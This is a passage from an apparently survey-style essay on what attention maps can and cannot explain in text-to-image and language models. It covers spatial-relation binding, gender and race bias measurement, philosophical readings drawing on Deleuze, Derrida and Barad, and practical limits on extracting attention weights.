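The two models were almost equally accurate on captions like those used in training, but adding "the" revealed a large difference. The table shows relation accuracy for the largest version of each model, including a third with a CLIP encoder:

| Form of the prompt | Random vectors | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "square is above circle" | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| "square is above the circle" | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
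| "square above the circle" | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| "the square is above the circle" | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

The T5 model still drew the correct shapes and colours but put them in the wrong places. Adding "the" before the second object changed that object's vector along some of the directions that represented spatial relations. In prompts of the second form, the first object ended up 34 pixels to the left of the second on average, in images 128 pixels wide. The average should have been close to zero because the test covered all eight directions equally.

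Wang and colleagues attribute this fragility to the T5 model's reliance on one token for both the object and the relation. This can't be the full explanation, because the CLIP model also depended mainly on the second shape word, yet adding "the" didn't harm it. "The" never appeared before an object in the training captions, so a T5 model trained on more varied text might be less fragile.

### A second study of small models

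*A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers* (Li and Wang, ICML 2026) examines a similar model with a T5 encoder and 36 cross-attention heads. Setting one head's output to zero cut spatial accuracy from 84% to 35%. Zeroing a second head as well brought the total loss to 64 percentage points, about 9 more than the sum of the losses from zeroing each head alone.

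These heads turned relation words into directional attention patterns, although Wang and colleagues had found that a T5 model hardly needed the relation words. The two models may have learned different solutions, or the heads may respond to relation words when they are present but be able to get the same information from other words. Hiding the relation words from Li and Wang's model would help show which explanation is right.

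Li and Wang also found a later stage, spread over the heads of another layer, that matched objects with their attributes. Removing this stage alone had almost no effect, but removing it together with heads in the first layer damaged colour and shape far more than the separate effects would predict. Tests that scored only the objects' positions would have missed this stage, as would a search for single heads with striking maps.

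### Evidence from larger models

Wang and colleagues also tried their method on PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained generator with a T5 encoder. The generator was poor at spatial relations, with meaningful accuracy on only 8 of 30 object pairs. For its best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information was in the relation word and some was in the nouns. One prompt is weak evidence, but it suggests that larger T5 models do not always rely on the second object's word.

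There is better evidence that token labels can mislead in large models. Li and colleagues found that fixed template tokens in Qwen-Image seem to help maintain an object's identity. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*. When FLUX.2 edits a picture, the text tokens, especially the padding, take up the colour and style of the reference image, even when the instruction mentions neither. They copied these tokens' vectors into a new run with an empty prompt and no reference image. The reference image's colour reappeared in 100% of tests and its style in 92%, but a person's exact identity, which passed directly between image tokens, never did.

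A word's vector can also reveal whether its object is missing. Baek and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the key vectors of object words in FLUX.1-dev. The best classifier used keys from the middle denoising steps and predicted with 91% accuracy whether an object would be in the final image. They then shifted these keys towards the pattern for a missing object, which made the model more likely to draw it. The score for six objects rose from 0.18 to 0.40. Changing the keys also changes the attention weights, but the classifiers' predictions were based on the vectors themselves. Early in generation, the signal is "missing" for every object, so it tracks an object's progress but doesn't explain why some objects never appear.

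Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, come closer to explaining why an object gets the wrong colour. They replaced feed-forward layers in FLUX.1-schnell with networks that use recognisable features, then traced how earlier features contributed to later ones. For "a white stop sign", features associated with red at the words "stop sign" outweighed those for "white". Across eight prompts with similar conflicts, the model used the requested colour in 36% of images. Suppressing the red feature in the image and three related text features raised this to 82%, but destroyed the object in 14%. A heat map for "white" would not show that "stop sign" also contributed red.

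The influence of text also depends on the denoising step. Text accounted for 90% of the contributions that the researchers traced in the first of four steps and 5% in the last. Suppressing a group of cat features removed the cat from 72% of images when done in the first two steps and from none when done in the last two. An attention map averaged over all four steps hides this difference. Mazur and colleagues held the attention weights fixed, so their analysis shows where information went but not why the model attended there.

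They also found that a text feature active on "dog" suppressed features for cats. Weakening the dog features alone turned a dog into a cat in 3% of images, but weakening them less and also reversing the suppressing feature did so in 36%. The model therefore seems to keep the two animals apart partly by inhibiting one of them. The experiment used prompts with only one of the animals, but if the same feature is active for "a cat and a dog", it could contribute to the cat's disappearance. An attention map would not reveal this inhibition, because attention weights are never negative.

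## Can attention maps explain how a model depicts different groups of people?

Attention maps can show roughly where a word such as "gender" matches a picture of a person. But each map describes only one picture, so maps can't explain why a model draws one group more often than another across many pictures. Researchers have learned more by changing parts of a model and counting how often each group then appears in its pictures.

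### How often, and how

Suppose a model draws 95 women and 5 men in 100 pictures of "a nurse". The prompt and model are the same each time, so only the starting noise determines which pictures show men. The 95% describes the model's outputs across the whole range of possible noise, but a heat map for "nurse" comes from a single run, so it can't show how often the model draws women. A second model that drew 50 women and 50 men could produce heat maps for its female nurses identical to the first model's.

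Averaging the maps of all 100 pictures would not necessarily help explain how often the model draws nurses as women. If "nurse" highlights the face and uniform of women and men alike, the average map looks the same whether the model drew 5 men or 50. Maps could help explain the frequency only if some feature of them early in denoising predicted the person's gender, and changing that feature changed how many women appeared.

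Attention maps are better suited to studying how gender appears within a single picture. For example, a map might show whether the model connects "nurse" with a woman's face or with a uniform that anyone could wear.

### Bias as overlap

Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025), in *BiasMap*, tried to measure such connections. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 100 pictures for each of 20 occupations, from prompts such as "A photo of the face of a nurse". These prompts don't mention gender or race, so the researchers used OVAM, which can map words outside the prompt. Their measure works as follows:

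1. Make one map for the occupation and another for gender or race.
2. Keep the 30% of pixels with the highest values in each map.
3. Calculate the IoU of the two regions.

They treat a high overlap as a sign that the model internally associates the occupation with gender or race. They compare this overlap with the gap between groups in the finished pictures. For gender, the gap is the difference between the share of men and the share of women, so a gap of 0.59 means that roughly 80 of every 100 people are one gender and 20 are the other.

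They also built a method to reduce the overlap. At each denoising step, it calculates a smooth version of the IoU and adjusts the model's noise prediction in the direction that lowers it. The table compares this method with four earlier ways of reducing bias:

| Method | Gender gap | Gender overlap | Race gap | Race overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.363 | 0.82 | 0.414 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.14 | 0.393 | 0.32 | 0.438 |
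| ITI-GEN | 0.17 | 0.358 | 0.58 | 0.403 |
| H-Space | 0.09 | 0.312 | 0.45 | 0.388 |
| UCE | 0.25 | 0.352 | 0.35 | 0.411 |
| BiasMap | 0.48 | 0.215 | 0.38 | 0.250 |

Fair Diffusion, used here to alternate the group named in the prompt, removed most of the gender gap, but the overlap rose slightly. BiasMap cut the overlap by 41% but left most of the gender gap. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a model can keep a hidden association between gender and occupation even when its output is balanced, and they recommend combining BiasMap with a method that balances the output.

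The results for that combination are hard to rely on. With Fair Diffusion added, the average gender overlap is 0.189 in the main results, but the appendix figures for the 20 occupations average 0.303. The appendix also lists exactly the same 20 gaps for race as for gender.

*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) gives better evidence that balanced output can hide a bias, without using attention maps. It uses a language model to search for readable prompts that bring out a bias. Models that researchers had already balanced on standard prompts became skewed again on some of these prompts, with up to 76% men in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The balancing had therefore not removed the bias, although this doesn't show that overlapping maps detect it.

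### Two words, one face

The maps for the gender and occupation words may overlap simply because both words describe the person in the picture, whether or not the model has a stereotype about the occupation. The prompts also asked for a photo of a face, so there is little else in the picture for the maps to highlight.

A rough calculation shows that the two regions could overlap as much as they do even if the words have no link beyond describing the same person. If each region covers 30% of the picture and both fall at random, they share 9% of the pixels and together cover 51%, which gives an IoU of 0.18, about half the averages for the unmodified model. If the person fills half the picture and both regions fall at random within that half, each region covers 60% of the person. The IoU is then 0.36 divided by 0.84, or 0.43, which is higher than the averages for both gender and race.

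Chakraborty and colleagues' results for separate occupations also fit this explanation. The pictures of journalists were split almost evenly by gender, with a gap of 0.02, yet the overlap was 0.434, among the highest. For mechanics the gap was 0.88, but the overlap was 0.175, no higher than for random regions. Across all 20 occupations, the correlation between gap and overlap in the published figures is about −0.3, which is too weak in so small a sample to show any relationship. They see this mismatch as evidence of a layer of bias that counting outputs does not detect. But the mismatch would be equally expected if the overlap had little to do with stereotypes.

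The example of an architect supports the same conclusion. After BiasMap reduced the overlap between the gender and occupation maps, the gender map stayed on the face and the occupation map moved to professional markers elsewhere in the picture. The new picture included something other than a face for the word "architect" to match. The reduced overlap doesn't show whether the model had become less likely to depict architects as men.

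The overlap also varied with resolution. It reached 0.48 for firefighters and gender in the blocks that work on a 64 by 64 grid, but in the first 16 by 16 block it was only 0.15 to 0.19 for the five occupations examined, about the same as for random regions. Chakraborty and colleagues infer that the model partly separates gender from occupation in its more abstract stages. Attend-and-Excite relies on 16 by 16 maps to track objects, so a researcher who did the same might have found almost no overlap beyond chance.

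### How well did the researchers test the measure?

One of two checks in the appendix to *BiasMap* tests whether the region highlighted for gender shows the person's gender. Accuracy was at least 98% with the top 30% of pixels, presumably for a classifier that saw only those pixels. As the highlighted region shrank, accuracy from the rest of the picture rose, and when the region covered about 25% of the picture, the rest revealed gender just as well.

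This check tests what a viewer could learn from the finished picture, though Chakraborty and colleagues present it as evidence of faithfulness. It doesn't test whether the model used that region to determine the person's gender, or whether overlap with the occupation's map measures an association.

The other check compares the map for "race" with maps for eight other words. The overlap was greater for words that CLIP's text encoder represents as more similar to "race". It was highest for "ethnicity", at 0.40, and was 0.25 for "language". This shows that the overlap varies with meaning, but similar text vectors tend to produce similar maps, whatever the model has learned about people. The average overlap between "race" and an occupation was 0.414, and for firefighters it was 0.566. This seems odd, because both figures are higher than the overlap between "race" and its near-synonym "ethnicity".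 If the maps for "race" and the occupation both covered the person's face, that would explain the result more easily than a stereotype linking race to an occupation more strongly than to ethnicity.

In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) develop a similar measure for image classifiers and acknowledge this weakness. If two attributes occupy the same part of an image, their maps will overlap even when the model uses different features to recognise each one. The paper's maps come from Grad-CAM, not attention weights, but the problem is the same.

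They also tested their measure on models with a known amount of bias, which *BiasMap* did not do. They trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, varying the share of birds shown against their matching background from 50% to 100%. As this share rose, the classifiers' maps shifted from the bird to the background, and their overlap with the bird's outline fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures fell from 0.81 to 0.21. The test works well because a bird and its background occupy different parts of the picture, unlike a nurse and the nurse's gender.

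An equivalent test for BiasMap would fine-tune several generators on pictures with different shares of female nurses and check whether the overlap changes with the share. A simpler control would replace "gender" with a word for a facial feature unrelated to the occupation, such as "chin". If the maps for "nurse" and "chin" overlap as much as those for "nurse" and "gender", the measure is detecting faces. Comparing the maps for "woman" and "man" would also help, because a map for "gender" can't show which gender the model associates with the job.

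The best evidence for Chakraborty and colleagues' interpretation is that reducing the overlap between attention maps also reduced the race gap, from 0.82 to 0.38. But their method changes the latent at every step and noticeably alters the pictures, which could shift the proportions by itself. Comparing their method with equally large random changes to the latent would show how much of the improvement came from separating the maps.

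### Early attempts to find where bias enters

Researchers had already tried to trace gender bias through the stages of image generation. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, took captions containing "person" and made versions with "woman" and "man", using the same starting noise for all three. They measured how similar the neutral version was to each of the others, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction:

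| | Text vectors, with "woman" | Text vectors, with "man" | Final latent, with "woman" | Final latent, with "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.767 | 0.790 |

The neutral version was closer to "man" at both stages and in the finished pictures. Wu and colleagues concluded that the bias starts in the text encoder and carries through the rest of the process. The figures don't establish this, because a similar pattern at two stages doesn't show that the earlier one caused the later one. The difference in the text vectors was 0.022 in one model and 0.002 in the other, while the difference in the latents was nearly the same in both. The models use different encoders, so the scales may not match, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that the text vectors determine the size of the bias.

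Wu and colleagues also sorted the objects in the pictures by whether the prompt named them and whether the DAAM map for any prompt word covered them. Objects that the prompt didn't name appeared at different rates for women and men. In one set of captions, for example, baseball teams appeared mostly with men and families mostly with women. Named objects showed no significant difference in most of the datasets. This pattern held whether or not a map covered the object, so the maps added little to a comparison of the prompt with the picture.

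*Generated Bias* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2024) measured how strongly occupations, sports and activities were associated with men or women, first in the prompts and then in the finished pictures, and attributed the difference to the diffusion stage, which follows the text encoder. The difference averaged 0.05 for subjects traditionally associated with women and 0.01 for those associated with men, in both Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2. However, both measurements used CLIP's vectors for the prompts and pictures, not anything inside the diffusion model. Similarities between two pictures may also be on a different scale from similarities between two texts, so some of the difference could come from CLIP.

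### Where does an unprompted choice happen?

Experiments inside the models had different results from either of these studies. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied how Stable Diffusion 1.5 depicts gender when the prompt doesn't specify it. They generated pictures from "a photo of a person", used a separate classifier to label the people as men or women, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict those labels from the model's internal vectors. Probes trained on vectors taken just after self-attention were substantially more accurate than those trained on vectors taken just after cross-attention.

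They then used the probes to steer the model. Each probe defines a direction from "man" to "woman" in the vector space, and adding some of that direction to the vectors should change the person's gender. The table shows how far the resulting proportions were from equal, with 0 as a perfect balance:

| | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
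| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |

For gender, 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.085 to about 56 to 44. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the noise contains independent hints, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, which self-attention combines into one consistent person. If so, heat maps for prompt words would not show this process, because they leave out self-attention.

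The researchers' software randomly steered each batch of pictures towards men or women. The even split came from that random choice, so it doesn't show that the model itself became less biased. It shows only that steering after self-attention is an effective way to control gender, and the model may normally determine gender elsewhere. When the researchers fine-tuned the layers instead of steering them, self-attention did better than cross-attention for gender but worse for age and race.

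The word in the prompt must also matter. The starting noise can explain why one picture of a nurse shows a man and another shows a woman, but not why the same model produces mostly women for "nurse" and mostly men for "mechanic". In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt affects the image only through cross-attention, so the difference between the two occupations has to originate there, even if self-attention later determines the gender shown in each image. Zaleska and colleagues used the word "person", so their main experiment doesn't test the effect of the occupation word. Swapping only the value vectors of "nurse" and "mechanic", while holding the noise and attention weights fixed, would help isolate that effect.

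Gender can also be changed without altering attention. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that most affected gender, age or race, then strengthened or weakened them. Some of the gender features controlled details such as hairstyle. In Zaleska and colleagues' comparison, this method reduced the gender score from 0.564 to 0.046, slightly better than steering, but reduced the race score only to 0.401.

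### When attention points to the right layer

Newer joint-attention models have to be tested separately. In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started two runs of FLUX.1-dev from the same noise, with prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race. Early in denoising, they copied the image tokens' vectors at one layer from one run into the other, then measured how close the resulting picture came to the one from the source run. The effect was largest at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54.

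Attention explained only some of these layers. At layer 18, image tokens attended strongly to the word for gender or race, even after the researchers accounted for the length of its value vector. Copying layer 26 had a large effect, but attention there was weak, both to that word and between parts of the image. A search for strong attention would therefore have missed this layer. Chen and colleagues suspect that its effect comes from feed-forward layers.

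They also steered the important layers in Stable Diffusion 3. On a scale from 0 (only one gender) to 1 (equal numbers of men and women), the score rose from 0.113 to 0.597. Steering random layers achieved about two-thirds of that gain, raising the score to 0.430, so control over gender is less concentrated than the four peaks in FLUX.1-dev might suggest. The prompts in the copying experiment named the gender or race, so that experiment shows where such a word takes effect. The model may use a different process to fill in a gender that the prompt doesn't mention.

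Zaleska and colleagues tested for such a difference in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A probe correctly classified whether a picture of a man came from "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a person" 62% of the time, and the figure for women was 71%, compared with 50% by chance. The internal vectors therefore differ only slightly. Steering directions learned from either kind of prompt balanced the output equally well.

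Chen and colleagues found that text vectors in Stable Diffusion 3 pick up information from the emerging picture, which further complicates the model's attention maps. When a prompt named only an occupation, its text vectors soon became more similar to those of a prompt that added the stereotypical group than to those of a prompt that added the opposite one. Steering only the image tokens reversed this drift. The map for "doctor" may therefore partly reflect the gender of the doctor in the picture. Chen and colleagues go further and describe a loop in which the altered text vectors strengthen the bias. To confirm that, they would need to stop the text tokens from attending to the image and see whether the proportions of the groups depicted changed.

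Attention gave a more useful lead in *Where Culture Fades* (2025), a study of image generators that accept prompts in many languages but often draw neutral or English-looking scenes. Shi, Li and colleagues compared prompts with and without a cultural description, such as "Chinese" before "clothes", and looked for the text-encoder layer where attention between the description and the noun stood out most. In one model, PEA-Diffusion, this was layer 16. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the features in that layer that responded to culture.

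The researchers tested these features by switching them off and asking two vision-language models which of 15 languages or regions each picture represented. Accuracy fell from 35.6% to 7.7%, close to guessing, but only to 33.0% when they switched off the same number of random features. The attention pattern had led them to a part of the model that affects the picture, although they needed the intervention to confirm this. Random features are a weak comparison, because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive at any moment and switching them off changes little. A fairer test would switch off equally active features unrelated to culture.

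## Do attention maps support philosophical accounts of difference in generative models?

Attention maps give little support to philosophical accounts of difference in generative models. Attention weights depend only on differences between scores in the same row, but those scores all come from the input the model is processing, so the maps can't show how an output differs from the training data or whether it is new. The accounts rest mostly on other facts about the models, combined with interpretations that no measurement could confirm or refute.

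### Difference and repetition in Deleuze

We usually think of difference as a comparison between two things that already exist. A baseball is smaller than a softball, but it would be the same baseball if nobody had invented softballs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Differential Ontology* explains that the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze reversed this order, treating relations of difference as basic and the identity of things as their result. It traces the idea back to Heraclitus, for whom a river is the river it is because ever-changing water flows through it.

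According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilles Deleuze (1925–1995)*, Deleuze similarly held that repetition never yields the same thing twice, so even a copy is something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilles Deleuze* describes the aim of his philosophy as finding the conditions that produce something new. A Deleuzian account of a generative model should therefore explain how the model does more than reproduce what it learned.

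### Does a language model repeat or copy?

The philosopher Jakub Mácha, in *The Mimesis of Difference* (2025), offers such an account of language models. It relies on Deleuze's distinction between bare repetition, which gives the same thing again, and clothed repetition, in which each instance takes up earlier ones and changes them. Andy Warhol's rows of Marilyn Monroe portraits are an example of the second kind, because the face recurs with different shading each time. The argument has four steps:

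1. A language model turns text into vectors, whose entries Mácha reads as "intensities" in Deleuze's sense.
2. Attention condenses these vectors into one another, and each layer echoes and redistributes the results of earlier layers. Mácha identifies this with clothed repetition.
3. The model's parameters, however, stay fixed while it runs. They determine how it transforms every input, much as Plato's eternal Forms serve as models for everything in the world.
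4. Current models are therefore closer to Plato than to Deleuze. A true "Dionysian machine", which would produce differences without any fixed original, would have to update its parameters with every prompt.

Mácha thinks that language models do more than copy but fall short of creative repetition in Deleuze's full sense. He also doubts that AI will ever remove the need for human artists, who supply the idea and choose among the results.

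The third step is a factual claim, and it is true of a model that isn't retrained between prompts. One might object that attention weights are not fixed, since the model recalculates them for every input. Mácha's best reply is that the fixed parameters determine those weights, so the same text always produces the same map.

The second step is also partly factual, because attention does build each vector partly from others. But it does so whether or not the model is copying. An induction head reproduces a token from earlier in the text using the same kind of weighted sum as any other head, and a model reciting a memorised poem would fit Mácha's description as well as one composing a new poem. A Deleuzian could answer that even the recital is a repetition with a difference, because it occurs in a new context. This is consistent, but it makes the claim true of every possible output, so the claim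 is an interpretation rather than a finding.

Mácha also gives a role to chance, which enters through temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks the next token. Temperature acts after the last layer, so two runs on the same prompt have identical attention maps until their tokens differ, and the maps do not show the random choice that separated them.

Other readings of Deleuze place difference elsewhere in a model. *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object* (2026) studies fine-tuning and describes a hallucination as the model's "only moment of genuine thought". An attention map could not settle whether that reading or Mácha's is better.

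### What softmax compares

The softmax might seem to offer firmer support. Suppose a head gives token i the score sᵢ, and we add the same number c to every score in the row. The weight of token i becomes

e^(sᵢ + c) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ + c) = (e^c · e^(sᵢ)) / (e^c · Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)) = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

The factor e^c cancels, so the weight does not change. Dividing one token's weight by another's gives

wᵢ / wₖ = e^(sᵢ − sₖ)

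A gap of 1 between two scores therefore makes one weight about 2.72 times the other, however large the scores are. We can work out the gaps between the scores in a row from a map, but not the scores themselves.

The same property hides whatever the tokens have in common. If we add one vector u to every key, every score in a row changes by the same amount, the dot product of the query with u, so the map does not change.

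*The Differance Engine* (Gunkel, 2026) draws on the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who built on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. On this view, a word gets its meaning from how it differs from other words, and that meaning is never complete because it depends on words still to come. Gunkel argues that language models put this into practice, since they represent words by their relative positions in a vector space and write one token at a time. He does not rely on the attention softmax, but it looks like a further example, because each score matters only relative to the others.

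The resemblance is limited in three ways. First, the property applies to the attention weights but not to the value vectors they multiply. If we add the same vector u to every value vector, the head's output changes by exactly u, because the weights sum to 1. The weights therefore depend on differences between tokens, but the output also includes what the tokens share.

Second, language models can work without this property. Gu and colleagues tested sigmoid attention, which lacks it, and their models predicted text about as well as models with softmax attention. If comparing scores were what made a language model an engine of difference, removing the comparison should have hurt its predictions more.

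Third, the scores differ in the everyday sense, because the head computes each one separately before the softmax compares them. The vectors used to compute them do depend on relations, since earlier layers mixed in information from other tokens, and this is the closest match between attention and Deleuze's idea. But each token also starts from its own learned vector, which residual connections carry forward, and an attention map doesn't show the vectors.

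A token's row in an attention map covers only the prompt and the text generated so far, not the training data, so it can't show whether a generated sentence is new. That requires searching the training data. At most, a map can suggest that a head is copying from earlier in the same text, as induction heads do.

Gunkel anticipates the complaint that such readings only swap technical terms for philosophical ones. He replies that it assumes a plain language free of wordplay, which Derrida denied could exist. This reply defends the vocabulary but doesn't identify anything a model would do differently if the reading were wrong. Gunkel also discusses a rival, Leif Weatherby, who argues that Saussure's older theory explains language models without Derrida's revisions. Both theories seem to fit the same mechanism, so it gives little reason to prefer either.

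### A testable use of Deleuze

Deleuze's ideas can still suggest experiments. *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025) proposes that a model's concepts are recurring differences between its internal vectors. The method pairs examples at random, subtracts one example's vector from the other's, and groups similar differences. The centre of each group is a direction in the vector space that may correspond to a concept, such as paintings by Van Gogh.

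They tested the method on five image, text and audio models, measuring how well single directions predicted 874 labelled attributes. The method had the lowest error of the unsupervised methods on 13 of 20 tasks, ahead of several kinds of sparse autoencoder.

Cornet and colleagues' method is not evidence for Deleuze's metaphysics, however. They also justify it by a standard statistical technique for separating groups, so someone who rejected Deleuze could still accept all their numerical results. The method also subtracts one finished vector from another, which compares two existing things, and Deleuze considered that kind of difference secondary. It doesn't use attention weights.

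### An image spread across layers

Another argument is about whether any single part of a model contains everything that goes into its output. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, contrasts diffusion models with two older kinds of image generator (generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders). In the older models, one compact vector determines almost everything about the picture, which Schaerf calls "synthesis in a strict sense". She describes diffusion models as "synthesis in a broad sense" because the information is complete only when all the parts are taken together.

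Her evidence comes from an experiment on several diffusion models. She generated two images in parallel and, at every denoising step, inserted one layer's output from the second image into the first. She repeated this for each layer. Some layers transferred the second image's structure, others its content, and others its colours and surface details, but no single layer transferred everything.

The positions of these layers varied between models. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the layers for content came after those for surface details, while in most of the other models they came first. In Kandinsky, all the important layers were in the decoder, the second half of the denoising network. Schaerf found a similar split between content layers and surface-detail layers in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, whose networks aren't divided into halves in this way.

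One layer's attention map therefore probably reflects only part of how the image formed, and the same layer may do a different job in another model. A DAAM heat map avoids choosing a layer by adding the maps from all of them, but this mixes layers that do different jobs. Schaerf replaced whole layer outputs rather than attention weights, so her results support these conclusions only indirectly.

She found layers whose main contribution a person can name, so the experiment does not show that single layers are unreadable. It also leaves open how much the layers duplicate one another, because she replaced them one at a time.

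The finished latent is also an obvious candidate for a part that determines the whole image, since the decoder turns it into pixels. Schaerf replies that this latent works more like a compressed image file, in that small changes to it don't produce meaningful variations and similar images don't have similar latents. She is best read as claiming that no part of a diffusion model both determines the image and organises images by meaning.

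Schaerf uses the varied layer positions to challenge the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models converge on similar internal representations because they learn the structure of the same reality. The variation is weak evidence against the hypothesis, since two models could develop similar representations at different depths. She accepts that the components may look alike but objects that their arrangement differs, so the dispute depends partly on what counts as similar. She also compares the layers to Kant's faculties of the mind, with structure as intuition and content as understanding, but this comparison is purely interpretive and the experiment's results don't depend on it.

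### Is the explanation inside the model?

In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) of Sony AI question the idea of reading explanations from a model at all. They argue that work on explainable AI usually assumes that the explanation already exists inside the model, that people can find it, and that neither the tool nor its user has much effect on what they find.

Their alternative comes from the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, who drew on Niels Bohr's account of quantum experiments. Light passing through two narrow slits forms a pattern of bright and dark bands, but the pattern disappears if the experimenter measures which slit each particle went through. Barad concluded that a measurement helps produce what it measures. Each measurement makes an "agential cut", a temporary boundary between observer and observed that reveals some things and excludes others.

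Applied to AI, this means that the model, the tool, the person and the setting together produce an explanation. A heat map is only a set of coloured pixels until someone adds a sentence such as "the model focuses on this region because it has learned to associate it with cats". Morreale and colleagues therefore want several explanations shown side by side, including conflicting ones.

Some of their evidence is empirical. They cite research in which one method produced several incompatible explanations, and note that attention heads often encode more than one meaning. In another example, researchers labelled a group of a language model's features "Michael Jordan", although some of the features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners.

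These cases show that explanations can be wrong or incomplete, but not that there was nothing to find. We can tell that the label "Michael Jordan" is a poor one because anyone can measure what the features respond to. Attention weights can be measured too. Everyone who records them from the same run gets the same numbers, and recording them doesn't change the output.

Morreale and colleagues have a good reply, because their third assumption is about how a tool affects knowledge, not how it affects the model's arithmetic. The question "where did the model attend to *monkey*?" has no definite answer until someone chooses the heads, layers and cut-off. In the test on animal pictures, changing only the cut-off made the maps match the animals noticeably worse. The map is partly a product of these choices, which is a strong reason to publish the choices with it.

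But once researchers have made their choices, they don't control the result. When Kamath and colleagues swapped the colour features in a model's queries, its answer about the banana could have stayed the same, which would have counted against their explanation. A follower of Barad could say that this intervention is another cut, and results do vary with the method, as they did when Basu and Chakraborty switched from deleting words to replacing them. Researchers should therefore report the method with the finding, but this variation doesn't show that the method created the finding.

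Morreale and colleagues say that an explanation becomes more credible when different methods repeatedly agree on it. The simplest reason for such agreement would be that the methods are responding to something in the model, though methods that share an assumption can also agree on a wrong explanation.

They also cite the philosopher Beatrice Fazi, who argues that human and machine abstractions share no common standard, so examining a model's internals may reveal nothing that people could translate. Induction heads are evidence against this as a general claim, because people can state their function in a sentence and have confirmed it by experiment. The weaker claim that much of a model's computation has no human equivalent could still be true.

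Morreale and colleagues propose showing several explanations together, but they call their framework primarily conceptual and have not tested it with users. They describe an imaginary interface for a music generator in which users might replace "sacred" with "religious" in a prompt, or mute part of the training catalogue, and compare how the music changes.

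## Who can read attention maps, and do the maps help them?

Anyone who can run an open model can extract its attention maps, but users of closed commercial models can't. Controlled studies have not shown that seeing the maps by itself makes people better at predicting or judging a model's behavior, although some users find them helpful.

### Getting hold of the weights

Attention weights exist only inside a running model, so extracting them requires the model's parameters and control of the software that runs it. A company that offers its model through a website normally returns only the output. In *AttentionBender*, Cole and Grierson (2026) looked at the interfaces of three commercial video generators, from OpenAI, Google and Runway, and found little more than a prompt box. The public knows about attention inside Claude Haiku 3.5 only from Anthropic's own researchers, and outsiders can't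 check their maps.

Even an open model may run on software that never stores the attention weights. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the full attention matrix has 10 billion entries per head, or about 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention therefore work through the matrix in small blocks, add each block's contribution to the output and discard the weights. To see a map, the user has to switch to slower code or recompute the weights from the queries and keys. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) presents a tool that uses attention weights to find the source sentences behind each sentence of a clinical summary. It describes "enabling attention output" as the only overhead, but that overhead could be considerable for a long document.

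Video makes the problem worse. Wan, the video model used in an earlier tool by Cole and Grierson, has 30 layers with 12 heads each, so a run of 25 denoising steps produces 9,000 maps for every prompt token. Each map covers all the frames.

### Layers without attention maps

An ordinary attention layer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. A linear attention layer instead folds the earlier text into a state of fixed size. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that this saves memory, but the model can no longer retrieve individual past tokens directly. A linear attention layer never produces a row of softmax weights. Researchers can calculate an equivalent grid of weights afterwards, but its entries can be negative and need not sum to 1.

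These layers are now common in open language models, usually mixed with ordinary attention layers. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), three of every four layers in Qwen3.5 use linear attention, so the largest version has ordinary attention in only 15 of its 60 layers. Those 15 also have gates on their outputs, which can block content that a map highlights. The smaller version of Nemotron-H has just 4 self-attention layers, alongside 24 layers of another design with a fixed-size state. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) reports the same three-to-one mixture in Solar Open 2, and Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* also lists Kimi Linear, Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 as mixed models.

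Not every developer has adopted these mixtures. The team behind the coding model Mellum 2 tried several and found all of them slower on the short inputs that a code editor sends (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). Amazon's Ergo uses sliding-window attention (Raschka, *Blog and Notes*, 2026). In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to recent ones, so a map exists but covers only nearby text. Tan and colleagues reviewed 59 model releases and found that mixtures were becoming more common, though the best open models still kept some way of retrieving individual tokens.

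A complete set of attention maps from Qwen3.5 therefore covers only a quarter of its layers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of every layer, so it can't run on such a model without modification.

### Predicting and correcting a model

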